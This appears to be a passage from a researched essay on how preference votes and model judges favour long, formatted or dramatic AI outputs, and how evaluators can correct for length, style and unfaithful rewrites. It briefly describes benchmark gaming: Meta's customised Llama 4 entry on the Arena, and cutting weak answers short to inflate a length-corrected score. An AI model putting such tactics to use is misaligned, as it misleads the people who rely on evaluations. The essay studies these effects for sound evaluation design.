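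Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that raters' preferences may explain why newer models overgeneralise. If raters favour confident, widely applicable answers, a model trained on their judgments will learn to drop qualifications. They point out that ChatGPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released only as a research preview, overgeneralised less than ChatGPT-4o, as one would expect of an unfinished model. But this is a single case, and a preview may already have had plenty of preference training. Anthropic also trains its models on preferences, yet the Claude models had some of the lowest rates of overgeneralisation. The explanation is plausible, but Peters and Chin-Yee didn't measure anyone's preferences.

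### What else differs when size differs

Post-training, the training a model receives after it has learned to predict text, can matter more than size. Extra training raised Phi Silica's score for avoiding invented content by 0.49 points and lowered its novelty score by 0.67. Its gaps with GPT-5-Chat on these scores were then 0.03 and 0.21. In West and Potts's study, raters also found differences between poems by Llama models of the same size but with different post-training. Differences between a small model straight from the developer and a large one trained for rewriting therefore mostly reflect their training.

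Prompts can have an equally large effect. In Peters and Chin-Yee's tests, DeepSeek overgeneralised in 26% of cases when asked simply for a summary and in 67% when told not to introduce inaccuracies, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 11% to 4%. The ranking of two models can therefore depend on the wording of the prompt. Giving both models the same prompt doesn't fully solve the problem. Tadimeti and colleagues found that long prompts with many instructions and examples, which suited large models, made Phi Silica's rewrites considerably worse.

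If a larger model writes more, raters may prefer its outputs for their length alone, and an evaluator could mistake this for a preference for dramatic writing. A word limit reduces the difference in length but also restricts how far either model can elaborate.

Model generation is the easiest of these to confuse with size. A newer model may be larger, but its developer has usually changed the training data and methods too. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the sizes of GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4, which came out seven months apart, so the differences between their automatic scores can't be attributed to size.

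Chakravorty (2026), in *Small Is Enough*, removed most of these differences by training four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, in the same way on the same data. Each model learned to turn machine-edited paragraphs back into one scientist's prose, and he tested them on 219 examples drawn from 73 new paragraphs. The larger models didn't produce longer text. At every size, the median rewrite was between 96% and 101% as long as its input. Content similarity stayed between 0.92 and 0.94, with no trend by size.

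The models had little opportunity to embellish, however, because they were imitating scientific prose and the system capped the length of their outputs. The similarity measure, BERTScore, is also not sensitive enough to detect subtle shifts. In a separate demonstration on three general passages, the smallest model left out the last two sentences of one passage and the material on brewing methods and social customs from another, while the largest kept most of the content. Yet the smallest model's average similarity score was 0.94 and the largest model's was 0.93. Since BERTScore missed the omission of whole sentences, it is unlikely to detect the omission of a hedge such as "may".

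Chakravorty also had five model judges rate how machine-written the paragraphs seemed, from 0 (completely human) to 10 (completely machine-generated). The average fell from 6.24 for the smallest model to 4.45 for the largest. These ratings come from rewrites of only eight source paragraphs, and the judges used the scale very differently from one another. But if people share the judges' impression, a larger model could win votes because its writing sounds more natural, even if it isn't longer or more dramatic.

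A search found no study in which people compared rewrites, style transfers or translations by different sizes of the same model, though one may exist. Such a study could train several sizes, as Chakravorty did, but on a task that leaves room for elaboration. One group would choose the better output in each pair, and another would mark expansive wording and changes of meaning. Suppose the larger model won 65% of all comparisons. If it still won 65% when both outputs were equally plain and faithful, expansive wording wouldn't explain its lead. If its share fell to 50% in those pairs, the critics would have good evidence that people preferred it for its wording.

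## Correcting preference scores for length and style

Evaluators can correct preference scores using votes they already have, which is easier than building a new experiment. They estimate how much length and formatting sway raters, then calculate what each system's score would be if its answers had matched its rivals' on both.

The method is useful for length and formatting, which a computer can count, but much less useful for checking whether a rewrite has kept the meaning.

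### How style control works

LMSYS introduced style control on Chatbot Arena in August 2024. For each pair of answers, it counts tokens, headers, bold passages and lists. The last three are written in Markdown, a notation that the site displays as formatted text.

A gap of 20 tokens means little between two long answers and a lot between two short ones, so LMSYS divides the difference by the total:

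z = (length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B)

The length feature, z, is the difference between the two answers' token counts divided by their sum. For answers of 520 and 500 tokens, z is 20/1020, or about 0.02. For answers of 40 and 20 tokens, it is 20/60, or about 0.33. LMSYS treats the formatting counts the same way, then rescales all four features to compare their effects.

The features then go into the Bradley–Terry model. If p is the probability that A wins, the log-odds of a win are ln(p/(1 − p)), and the extended model is

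log-odds that A wins = (β_A − β_B) + γ_1 · z_1 + γ_2 · z_2 + γ_3 · z_3 + γ_4 · z_4

Here β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models, and each γ is the effect of one style feature, which is the same for every model. Regression finds the strengths and style effects that best fit the votes. It can separate them because raters compare the same two models on many requests, and A's answer is longer than B's on some and shorter on others. If A wins more often when its answer is longer, the γ for length goes up.

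In an invented example, model A is stronger than model B by 0.10. Its answer is longer by 0.8 on the rescaled measure, and the formatting is identical. With a length coefficient of 0.25, the log-odds that A wins are 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.30, which is a 57.4% chance. The style-controlled ranking uses only the 0.10 difference in strength, which would give A a 52.5% chance if the answers were the same length.

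LMSYS fitted the model with all four features, with formatting alone and with length alone.

| Features in the model | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length has by far the largest effect. Between two equally strong models, one unit of extra length gives an answer a 56.2% chance of winning, and one unit of extra headers gives it 50.6%. The second row also shows that the coefficient for lists more than triples when the statistical model omits length, presumably because long answers tend to contain more lists, so some of the effect of length is wrongly attributed to lists.

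The correction moved some models a long way. The table gives overall ranks, which models share when their scores are too close to separate.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
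| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The two "mini" models lost the most. This partly supports the critics, because both had ranked alongside much larger models partly due to how they presented their answers. Claude 3 Opus gained more from the formatting correction than from the length correction, so length isn't the main issue for every model. LMSYS wrote that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but its overall rank didn't change, and on hard requests it moved only from fourth to third.

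### Tone and emoji

Controls for length and formatting don't account for an answer's tone. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, from April 2025, added controls for tone and the number of emoji. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted answers into five classes, from very negative to very positive, under instructions to ignore the subject and judge only the chatbot's manner. One example of a very positive answer, to a question about an actor's dog, calls the question "very specific and delightful" and ends by wishing the user happy fact-hunting.

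Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of comparisons and negative ones in 78%. Neutral answers lost to answers in every other tone except negative, and even very negative answers beat them 54% of the time. Arena suggests that the last result comes from users who ask the chatbot to "roast" them and reward it for doing so.

These win rates also reflect other differences between the answers, since a cheerful answer may be longer or come from a better model. In a regression that included length, formatting and model identity, the coefficient was 0.029 for a very positive tone and −0.026 for a neutral one, compared with 0.238 for length. The coefficient for emoji was −0.004, so emoji seem to have had little effect on votes after accounting for tone and length.

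The correction lowered the ranks of Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, which LMArena describes as models with strong stylistic and emotional appeal. The more subdued Claude 3.7 moved up.

Tone is the feature in these corrections most similar to vividness, but it is not a close match. The classifier records whether a chatbot sounds friendly or dismissive towards the user. A rewrite that turns a slight fall in sales into "a stark warning" is dramatic but not friendly, so the classifier might well label it neutral. If the classifier labelled it negative, the correction would raise its score, because negative answers tend to lose votes.

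### The experimental Llama 4 Maverick

The same month, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick to the public, and users noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers they had seen on the Arena. The model Meta had entered there, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", ranked second behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

LMArena responded on 8 April 2025 that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced by the programmer and blogger Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons, promised to add the version Meta had released, and tightened its rules.

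According to AI News, Meta told reporters that it experiments with many versions of its models and that this one was "optimized for conversationality". heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the Arena's rules hadn't expressly forbidden customised models and that the model's name included the word "experimental". But Meta hadn't said that the results came from a different model than the one people could download.

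The released version did far worse. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* cites a user's 11 April post that put it in 32nd place. AI News reported that it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Style control had accounted for only a little of this difference. With style control on, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. If the two versions had differed only in length and formatting, the corrected rank should have been near 32nd. Either raters liked something about the experimental version's style other than length and formatting, or Meta's customisation had also made its answers more useful. The ranks don't show which explanation is right, or whether either version was accurate.

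Critics of preference scores often cite this episode. It shows that a developer can move a model up many places in the ranking by training it to please voters, but not that the voters were wrong to prefer its outputs.

### What leaderboards correct for now

According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena went back to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, without style control, as the default on its leaderboard for models that search the web in August 2025, because style affected votes differently there. The wording implies that style control was already the default on other leaderboards.

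Answers may also differ in their citations, which a term for length or headers wouldn't pick up. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, 2026) found that users were swayed by the number of citations in an answer even when the cited pages didn't support its claims. This is a clear case of raters trusting a sign of reliability without checking it, much as the critics allege.

In May 2026 Arena began to count votes from ordinary conversations that it had turned into comparisons partway through. It found two new biases in these votes, towards the answer on the left and towards models from the same organisation as the model that had written the earlier replies, and added a term to the regression for each. Correcting for position is easier to defend than correcting for length, because nobody thinks an answer is better for being on the left.

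Other leaderboards have adopted the same approach. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) interrupts people's conversations with a chatbot and asks them to compare the current model's next reply with another model's. In its data, an answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of comparisons, while one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Controlling for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth. (The released Llama 4 Maverick tied for last among the 13 versions on the board.)

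Scale AI also controls for formatting and for how long each answer takes to load. Users preferred slower answers. Scale AI suspects that they took the delay as a sign that the model was thinking harder, but accepts that the cause may be something it didn't measure. For example, the slower answers may have been better in some respect, in which case the correction penalises slow models for their quality.

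### Correcting model judges

Two other studies concern model judges, and it is easy to read more into them about people than they contain. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, worked on a benchmark in which a version of GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 requests with those of a fixed baseline model, also a version of GPT-4. They predicted the judge's choices with

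log-odds that m beats b = (θ_m − θ_b) + φ_m · tanh(d/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · g_x

The first term is the difference in strength between the model and the baseline. In the second term, d is the difference in length and s is the standard deviation of such differences. The function tanh flattens at −1 and 1, so a huge difference in length counts for little more than a large one. The last term accounts for some requests being harder for the baseline than others. Unlike the Arena's regression, this one gives each model its own length coefficient, φ_m. Dubois and colleagues set d to zero and average the predictions over all 805 requests to get the corrected win rate.

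The correction was tested by telling models to be as concise or as detailed as possible. The figures are win rates in per cent.

| Model | Score | Concise | Standard | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | Uncorrected | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | Corrected | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Claude 2.1 | Uncorrected | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 |
| Claude 2.1 | Corrected | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |

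A developer could raise GPT-4's score by 14 points with one sentence of instructions before the correction, but by less than 2 points after it. Claude 2.1's corrected score still rose by 5 points when the model gave more detail, either because the correction is incomplete or because the detail improved its answers.

The corrected scores also matched the Arena's rankings better. The rank correlation across 38 models rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though Dubois and colleagues give a p-value of 0.07 for the improvement, so it may be due to chance. The Arena's rankings had no style control at the time, so they included any preference its users had for length. The higher correlation therefore suggests that the model judge had rewarded length more than people did, although Watts and colleagues found people slightly more biased than GPT-4 in Indian languages. The correlation doesn't show that the corrected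 scores are free of people's own bias. Dubois and colleagues call the Arena a "silver standard" and acknowledge that its users may focus on surface features.

A developer can also exploit the correction by cutting a model's weak answers to a few characters and leaving the strong ones at full length. The regression then attributes the losses to shortness and predicts a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's outputs, the score rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. They then added a penalty that makes the regression attribute as much as possible to the model itself before attributing anything to length, which cut the gain to 8.5 points.

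Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, asked why length wins in the first place. They split an answer's quality into two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability covers correctness, consistency and freedom from abuse, and doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, measured by conditional entropy. Longer answers usually have more of it.

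In one test, researchers pasted GPT-4's answer three times in a row, which tripled its length without adding information, and the judge preferred the original. Long answers full of unrelated detail also lost. When the researchers asked GPT-4 for comprehensive answers, its win rate went up. Much of the judge's apparent preference for length may therefore be a preference for information.

Hu and colleagues matched answers by length before comparing them, instead of correcting for length afterwards. They had GPT-4 write reference answers in five length bands, from 0–200 words to 800–1,000, and compared each answer with a reference from its own band. People also judged a sample. The table gives win rates in per cent for GPT-4 under three instructions, the last of which asked for detail, relevance and logic together.

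| Instruction | People, usual reference | Judge, usual reference | Judge, length-controlled | People, matched reference | Judge, matched reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Quality | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the length-controlled score is unreliable because it differs from people's votes by 7 to 24 points. This test is harsh because the score estimates what the judge would choose if the answers were equally long, while the votes in the first column compare answers of different lengths. Against people's votes on answers of matched length, the score is off by 6, 2 and 10 points. It is still less accurate than matching lengths directly, but much more accurate than it appeared in the original comparison.

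Matching by length also has problems. Answers of 40 and 190 words fall in the same length band, which may be why the concise answers still lost about 70% of the time. Hu and colleagues also warn that lengthening or shortening a reference to fit a band may change its quality. GPT-4 both wrote and judged the references, and in September 2026 Arena reported that model judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do.

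They also used matching to check how much of the gain from preference training comes from length. Preference training lengthened the answers of TÜLU 2, an open model, and raised its win rate at all three sizes they tested. With matched references, 68% to 84% of the percentage-point gain remained.

### Padding or content?

The Arena's estimates come from votes on answers whose length was not randomly assigned. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where a model that works through the steps will write more and may also give a better answer because of them. If the longer answer wins for that reason, the regression still attributes the win to length.

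In the earlier calculation, length added 0.20 to A's log-odds, and style control removed all of it, leaving A with a 52.5% chance. If only a fifth of the length effect came from padding and the rest from useful explanation, a fair correction would remove 0.04, leaving log-odds of 0.26 and a 56.5% chance. The defenders' complaint about penalising length therefore applies to style control too, and we can't tell from votes alone how large the fair correction should be.

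Evaluators could separate the effect of padding from that of added content in two ways. One is to vary length deliberately, as Hu and colleagues did with their tripled answers, but with human judges. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting. The other is to measure content directly. *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025) used software to break the answers in about 7,000 Search Arena comparisons into individual facts, or "nuggets", and found that answers with better scores for important facts tended to win. Adding the difference in nugget scores to the regression would bring the length coefficient closer to the effect of padding.

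Even a perfect measure of content would not solve the main problem with rewriting, which is that the style-control formula counts tokens and does not measure the difference in meaning between "tumbling" and "fell slightly". For the two rewrites of the sales sentence, of ten and fourteen words, the length feature is 4/24, or 0.17 before rescaling, so style control would lower the expansive version's score. If the expansive version is shortened to seven words, the feature is −3/17, or −0.18, and the correction raises its score, although it still says sales tumbled. Neither rewrite has headers, lists or bold text.

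The preference for "tumbling" also remains in the calculation. If a system often dramatises and raters like it, the regression attributes those votes to the system's strength, β, because no other term accounts for them. The published score then counts the dramatic wording as substance.

### Adding faithfulness to the regression

An evaluator could fix this by measuring faithfulness and adding it as another term. Suppose someone has checked both rewrites against the source and given each a 1 if it keeps the meaning and a 0 if it doesn't. If F is A's mark minus B's, then

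log-odds that A wins = (β_A − β_B) + style terms + δ · F

The coefficient δ is the weight raters give to faithfulness when they vote. If δ is 0.25, a faithful rewrite would beat an otherwise equal unfaithful one 56.2% of the time. If δ is zero, changes of meaning would not affect votes, though δ can't show whether raters missed the changes or accepted them.

The evaluator should next replace the raters' weight on F, the difference in faithfulness, with one that suits the task. Setting F to zero, as style control does with style differences, would score the systems as if they were equally faithful and leave the less faithful one unpenalized. In an invented example, A's strength is 0.20 higher than B's, but A keeps the meaning in 60% of its rewrites and B in 90%, so F averages −0.3.

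| Treatment of faithfulness | Log-odds for A | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' own weight (0.25) | 0.20 − 0.075 = 0.125 | 53.1% |
| F set to zero, as in style control | 0.20 | 55.0% |
| Evaluator's weight (2) | 0.20 − 0.60 = −0.40 | 40.1% |

Correcting for faithfulness in the same way as length would make the less faithful system look better than it did in the raw votes. Giving faithfulness a weight of 2 reverses the ranking, but that weight cannot be estimated from votes, however many are collected. It depends on the evaluator's judgment about the task, so a hospital should probably choose a different weight from a greeting-card company.

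Arena already does something similar for factual accuracy. In July 2026 it introduced a leaderboard that combines votes with labels for false claims, which have a default weight of 25%. Arena says this makes it essentially impossible for a model to reach the top if it has poor factuality, or if it is accurate but people find it unhelpful. To produce the labels, Arena checked more than 2 million claims from about 130,000 text comparisons and 40,000 search comparisons. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* explains that style control estimates how much presentation sways voters, while the factuality labels identify the errors themselves.

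Factuality labels wouldn't be enough for rewriting. A fact-checker can't look up a company's unpublished quarterly sales, and a true statement can still be unfaithful to the source. The labels have to come from comparing the output with the source text, which limits the usable data. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* describes a 2025 release of 140,000 text conversations, but only requests that supply a text to rewrite, translate or summarise would be useful.

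The people who label faithfulness should be different from the people who vote, so that liking an output doesn't affect the labels. The labels also need to be reliable, because random mistakes in F pull δ towards zero and make raters seem less concerned about meaning than they are. If agreement between labelers is as weak as it was for cause and scope in the Wührl study, the distortion could be serious.

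The data must also include vivid rewrites that keep the meaning and plain ones that change it. If every vivid rewrite is unfaithful, the regression can't separate the effect of vividness from the effect of the changed meaning. Suppose one comparison in five pits a faithful rewrite against an unfaithful one, and the true value of δ is 0.25. It would take roughly 3,100 comparisons to bring the standard error down to 0.08, about a third of that value. If the difference in vividness also had a correlation of 0.8 with the difference in faithfulness, it would take roughly 8,700 comparisons to reach the same standard error. An evaluator who can choose which rewrites to show could remove that correlation and would then need far fewer.

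## Designing an evaluation in which faithfulness counts

What raters reward may depend largely on the question they are asked, although critics and defenders both tend to treat raters' preferences as fixed. The same person might favour a long summary when asked for a score out of five, and a faithful one when asked whether the summary keeps a particular fact. If so, an evaluator who wants faithfulness to count should start by changing the question.

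### Four questions about the same summaries

Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, tested how much the question matters for news summaries. In the study, which ACL, a computational linguistics conference, published in 2023, they took 100 articles that 12 systems had summarised. Raters from a single pool of qualified Mechanical Turk workers judged the summaries under four protocols:

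- Prior preference: score the summary from 1 to 5 without seeing the article.
- Coverage: read the article, then score from 1 to 5 how well the summary covers its important information.
- Match to a reference: score from 1 to 5 how similar the summary's content is to that of a reference summary supplied with the article.
- Single facts: say whether the summary contains one particular fact from the reference summary, yes or no.

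For the last protocol, the researchers split each reference summary into short facts, which they call atomic content units. A summary's score is the share of these facts it contains. They also calculated an adjusted score that penalizes summaries longer than the reference.

| | Prior preference | Coverage | Match to reference | Single facts (adjusted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with prior preference | – | 0.93 | −0.06 | 0.05 |
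| Correlation with length | 0.83 | 0.88 | −0.55 | −0.30 |
| Agreement between raters | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.76 |

The correlations compare the average scores of the 12 systems. Raters who had read the article scored the systems much as raters who hadn't seen it did, which suggests that many of them reported a general impression when asked about coverage. A follow-up with four annotators supports this. Their coverage scores correlated at 0.40 with their own prior preferences, but at only 0.19 with other people's coverage scores for the same summaries.

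Longer summaries have room for more facts, so the link between coverage scores and length is weaker evidence against the raters than it seems. Calculated from the averages that Liu and colleagues publish, the correlation between a system's average length and its unadjusted share of reference facts is about 0.76. The system with the longest summaries included 44.5% of the facts, and the one with the shortest included 36.4%. After the adjustment for length, their scores were 34.9 and 34.1. Raters who favoured longer summaries for coverage were therefore partly right, though those who never saw the article couldn't have known that.

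The agreement figures are the best evidence for the third view. Workers from the same pool scored between 0.22 and 0.35 on the general questions and 0.76 on single facts, on a measure where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Some of the improvement comes from the format, since a yes-or-no question leaves less room to disagree than a five-point scale. The 0.76 also covers a larger collection of summaries. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that people can agree on a wrong answer.

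The question also changed which system looked best. In a comparison of four systems, GPT-3, then a leading model, received the highest coverage score (3.76) but included the smallest share of reference facts (27%). BRIO, a smaller model trained on this kind of summary, scored 3.49 for coverage and included 43% of the facts. GPT-3's summaries were on average exactly as long as those of another small model, BART, which scored 3.52, so length doesn't explain GPT-3's lead over BART. But raters liked the reference summaries least, scoring them 2.94, so a system that leaves out reference facts may have chosen better ones.

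Checking single facts in this way measures only what a summary leaves out, so invented details don't lower its score. For rewriting, an evaluator can check in both directions, looking for the source's facts in the output and for the output's claims in the source. The source sentence about sales contains three facts: sales fell in the second quarter, the fall was slight, and it came after the new pricing began. The expansive rewrite keeps two of them. In the other direction, the rewrite contains four claims: sales fell, they fell steeply, the pricing caused it, and the months ahead look bad. The source supports only the first.

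### Asking which rewrite keeps the intent

In *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked people comparing rewrites a question about meaning. They introduced ToxiRewriteCN, a collection of offensive Chinese messages with clean rewrites that keep the original emotion. Language models often make such messages too polite when rewriting them. For example, a complaint about a slow delivery can lose its anger along with its insults, so the company may not realise how unhappy the customer is.

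Annotators compared two rewrites of each of 100 messages. One kept the emotion, which the researchers call the neutral version, and the other was over-polite. The annotators were asked to choose the rewrite that better preserved the user's intent while removing the toxicity, and they chose the neutral one 79 times.

This fits the third view, but Wang and colleagues asked only one question, so the result can't show that the question made the difference. The neutral rewrite was probably also livelier, because it still sounded annoyed. A rater who liked forceful wording would have made the same choice as one who cared about the user's intent.

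A better test would show the same pairs to a second group and ask only which rewrite is better. If that group chose the neutral version 55 times, asking about intent would have added 24 percentage points. The test should also include pairs in which the more forceful rewrite is less faithful, since those are the pairs critics worry about.

### Showing the source and defining a change

The most basic safeguard is to show raters the source. Reading it takes a few extra seconds for a one-sentence rewrite but could take an hour for a long report. An evaluator may then have to show only the relevant passages and accept that raters will miss contradictions with the rest of the source.

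Giving raters the source isn't enough by itself. In the summary study, the raters who scored coverage had the article, yet their scores closely matched the preferences of people who didn't. Raters also need a question that they can't answer without consulting the source.

They also need to know what counts as an unacceptable change. "Keep the meaning" leaves each rater to decide whether "tumbled" is an exaggeration of "fell slightly" or just a livelier way to put it. Examples can settle many such cases in advance. Instructions for business reports and medical leaflets might include these:

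| Source | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Sales fell slightly. | Sales dipped. | Sales tumbled. |
| The drug may shorten recovery. | The drug could shorten recovery. | The drug shortens recovery. |
| Sales fell after the new pricing began. | Sales fell once the new pricing took effect. | Sales fell because of the new pricing. |
| The council rejected the plan. | The council turned the plan down. | The council callously rejected the plan. |

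The evidence for this safeguard is mostly indirect. Raters in the Phi Silica pilot, whose instructions included information preservation, penalised subtle changes of meaning. But the annotators in the Wührl study agreed only weakly about cause and scope even though they had labels to choose from, so a definition won't settle every disagreement.

Writing examples takes little time, but it builds the evaluator's own standard into the results. Someone who thinks "tumbled" is acceptable in a headline will disagree with the table above. The evaluator should publish the instructions with the scores so that readers can see which standard the raters applied.

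### Separate questions about meaning and style

Two 2026 studies of authorship style use separate questions for meaning and style. Their systems are meant to rewrite a text in another writer's style without changing its meaning, and a model can easily do well on one and badly on the other.

In *AuthorMix*, Thillainathan, Lee and colleagues (2026) had five systems each rewrite 50 sentences from literary texts. Three people judged each of the 250 rewrites. They scored how well the meaning was preserved, from 0 (substantially changed) to 2 (fully preserved), and said whether the rewrite was grammatical. For style, they saw five texts by the target author and five by the source author, and picked the set that the rewrite resembled more. A system whose rewrites were no closer to one author than the other would score about 0.50 on style.

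| System | Meaning (0–2) | Grammar (0–1) | Style (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuthorMix | 1.61 | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.1 with examples | 1.51 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| STYLL | 1.27 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| TinyStyler | 1.13 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| ASTRAPOP | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.57 |

GPT-5.1 kept the meaning better than STYLL, an older prompt-based method, but STYLL came closer to the target style. If raters had only picked the better rewrite, the winner would have depended on how each rater weighed meaning against style, and the result wouldn't have shown why it won. One of STYLL's rewrites turned "I want to tell you something" into "I have a burning desire to share with you everything", which is expansive but obviously changes the degree. Scoring style and meaning separately lets a rater credit the style and still mark down the meaning.

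However, the answers were unreliable. Agreement was 0.32 for meaning, 0.19 for grammar and 0.11 for style, on the same scale as in the summary study. For the meaning of GPT-5.1's rewrites, it was −0.03, no better than chance. Most of those rewrites scored well, which lowers this measure of agreement, but strong models may also make changes that are harder to judge. An average of 1.51 can be useful for comparing systems even if the scores for single sentences are too unreliable to use alone.

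In *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026) also control which text raters see. Raters compare the same two rewrites with a sample of the target author's writing to judge style, and with the source to judge meaning. This directs their attention to the right text for each question, since the source can't help them judge the target author's style. They can answer "tie" or "neither" to both questions.

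Tran and colleagues report only one tally for their 70 test items. Raters chose the new system, A3S, in 114 judgments and its rival, TinyStyler, in 71, with 25 ties. They don't specify whether raters were judging style, meaning or both, which could be important. In one of the paper's examples, the writer of the source text says that the manager, Mourinho, clearly thinks Rooney can still play an important part at the club. A3S's version has plenty of style, ending "lol no u r soooo wrong lol", but it omits Mourinho and so loses the reason for the disagreement.

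Tran and colleagues also chose the shortest test items available, to reduce the amount of reading. Changes of meaning are easier to spot in short texts, so raters would probably do worse on texts of ordinary length.

Separate questions can't make careless raters check accuracy. Wu and Aji's study showed this when separate accuracy ratings failed to help crowd workers. Giving the two questions to different people would keep raters' tastes out of the meaning scores, but the evaluator would have to pay for two sets of readings.

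The cost is moderate for short texts. Thillainathan and colleagues used 55 participants for about 25 minutes each, or roughly 23 hours. At the $15 an hour that Tran and colleagues paid, that would cost about $345 before platform fees and rejected sessions.

### Marking the words that are wrong

Raters can highlight and classify each error instead of scoring meaning, since a score of 1 doesn't show what went wrong. The professionals in the Freitag study did this using Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), the standard scheme in translation.

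A rater highlights the faulty words and picks a category, such as accuracy, fluency, terminology or style. Accuracy includes additions, omissions and mistranslations. The rater then decides how serious the error is. In the Freitag version, where lower totals are better, a major error adds 5 points and most minor errors add 1. A minor punctuation error adds 0.1, and a translation too poor to mark error by error adds 25.

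In the expansive rewrite of the sales sentence, a rater might mark "tumbling", "sent" and the closing warning as three major accuracy errors, for a total of 15 points. A faithful rewrite with one awkward phrase and a missing comma would get 1.1 points. If another rater marked the same three accuracy errors as minor, the expansive rewrite would get only 3 points, so the instructions need examples of severity as well as of error types.

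The evaluator should also keep the accuracy total separate from the other categories, because if they are added together, good style can again make up for changed meaning. For example, four major fluency errors would give a faithful but badly written sentence 20 penalty points, making it look worse than the embellished one.

Error marking has its strongest support in the Freitag and Tan studies of translation, where it revealed accuracy problems that overall scores had largely hidden. But it requires training and takes longer than choosing a favourite. Raters also need to be able to mark the source, because an omission leaves no words to highlight in the output.

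### Planting changes to see who notices

An evaluator who finds few changes of meaning needs to know whether the systems were faithful or the raters missed the changes. Planted pairs can help answer this. The evaluator takes a faithful rewrite, changes its meaning in one known way, and mixes the result in with the real comparisons.

Thillainathan and colleagues included two attention checks in every session of 20 items and excluded people who failed them, which removes raters who aren't reading. A planted shift in certainty or degree can do this too, but it also measures whether careful readers notice the kind of change that matters for faithfulness.

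Suppose raters flag 28 of 40 planted shifts, a hit rate of 70%, and wrongly flag 2 of 40 rewrites known to be faithful, a false-alarm rate of 5%. They then flag 20% of a system's real outputs. The evaluator can estimate how many really changed the meaning:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

This gives (0.20 − 0.05) / (0.70 − 0.05), or about 23%. The correction is small here, but it could be much larger for a system with a confident style, because crowd workers in the Hosking study marked a smaller share of the errors in assertive text. If raters caught only 40% of the planted shifts in assertive rewrites, the same 20% flag rate would imply a true rate of about 43%.

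Evaluators need to plant shifts in meaning in both plain and expansive wording. Otherwise, a system could seem faithful because its style hides its errors. They also need to plant enough shifts, since a score of 28 out of 40 has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

Someone has to write each planted pair, and rating it takes time away from comparing real outputs. The writer's shifts may also be more obvious than a model's, which would make raters seem better at noticing shifts than they are. Using shifts that experts have found in real outputs would reduce this problem.

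### Training raters or simplifying the task

In the Freitag study, professional translators distinguished good translations from bad ones much better than crowd workers did. Raters of medical or legal texts also need to know the subject, because those who don't may not see that a small change of wording matters.

Trained annotators can hold a model to a strict definition. To build ToxiRewriteCN, Wang and colleagues trained three native Chinese speakers with postgraduate degrees in computer science. The annotators reviewed drafts by Qwen-Max, a strong Chinese model, for toxicity and changes of emotion. They accepted 482 drafts, rewrote 1,085 and discarded the rest. They then checked one another's work and removed only 11 more. No untrained group reviewed the same drafts, so the study doesn't show how much the training helped.

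Simplifying the task may replace some of the training. In the summary study, Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a qualification test checked single facts consistently, with an agreement of 0.76. But this shifts much of the skilled work to the researchers. Liu and colleagues wrote nearly 22,000 facts themselves and spent more than 150 hours on annotation to build the collection. That work is worthwhile when many systems summarise the same articles, because the evaluator can reuse the facts, but less so when every user supplies a new text.

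### Reporting both results and applying a gate

An evaluator should report how often raters preferred each system and how often each system changed the meaning. A reader can then see whether a popular system is also faithful. If someone needs a single ranking, a faithfulness gate can combine the two results.

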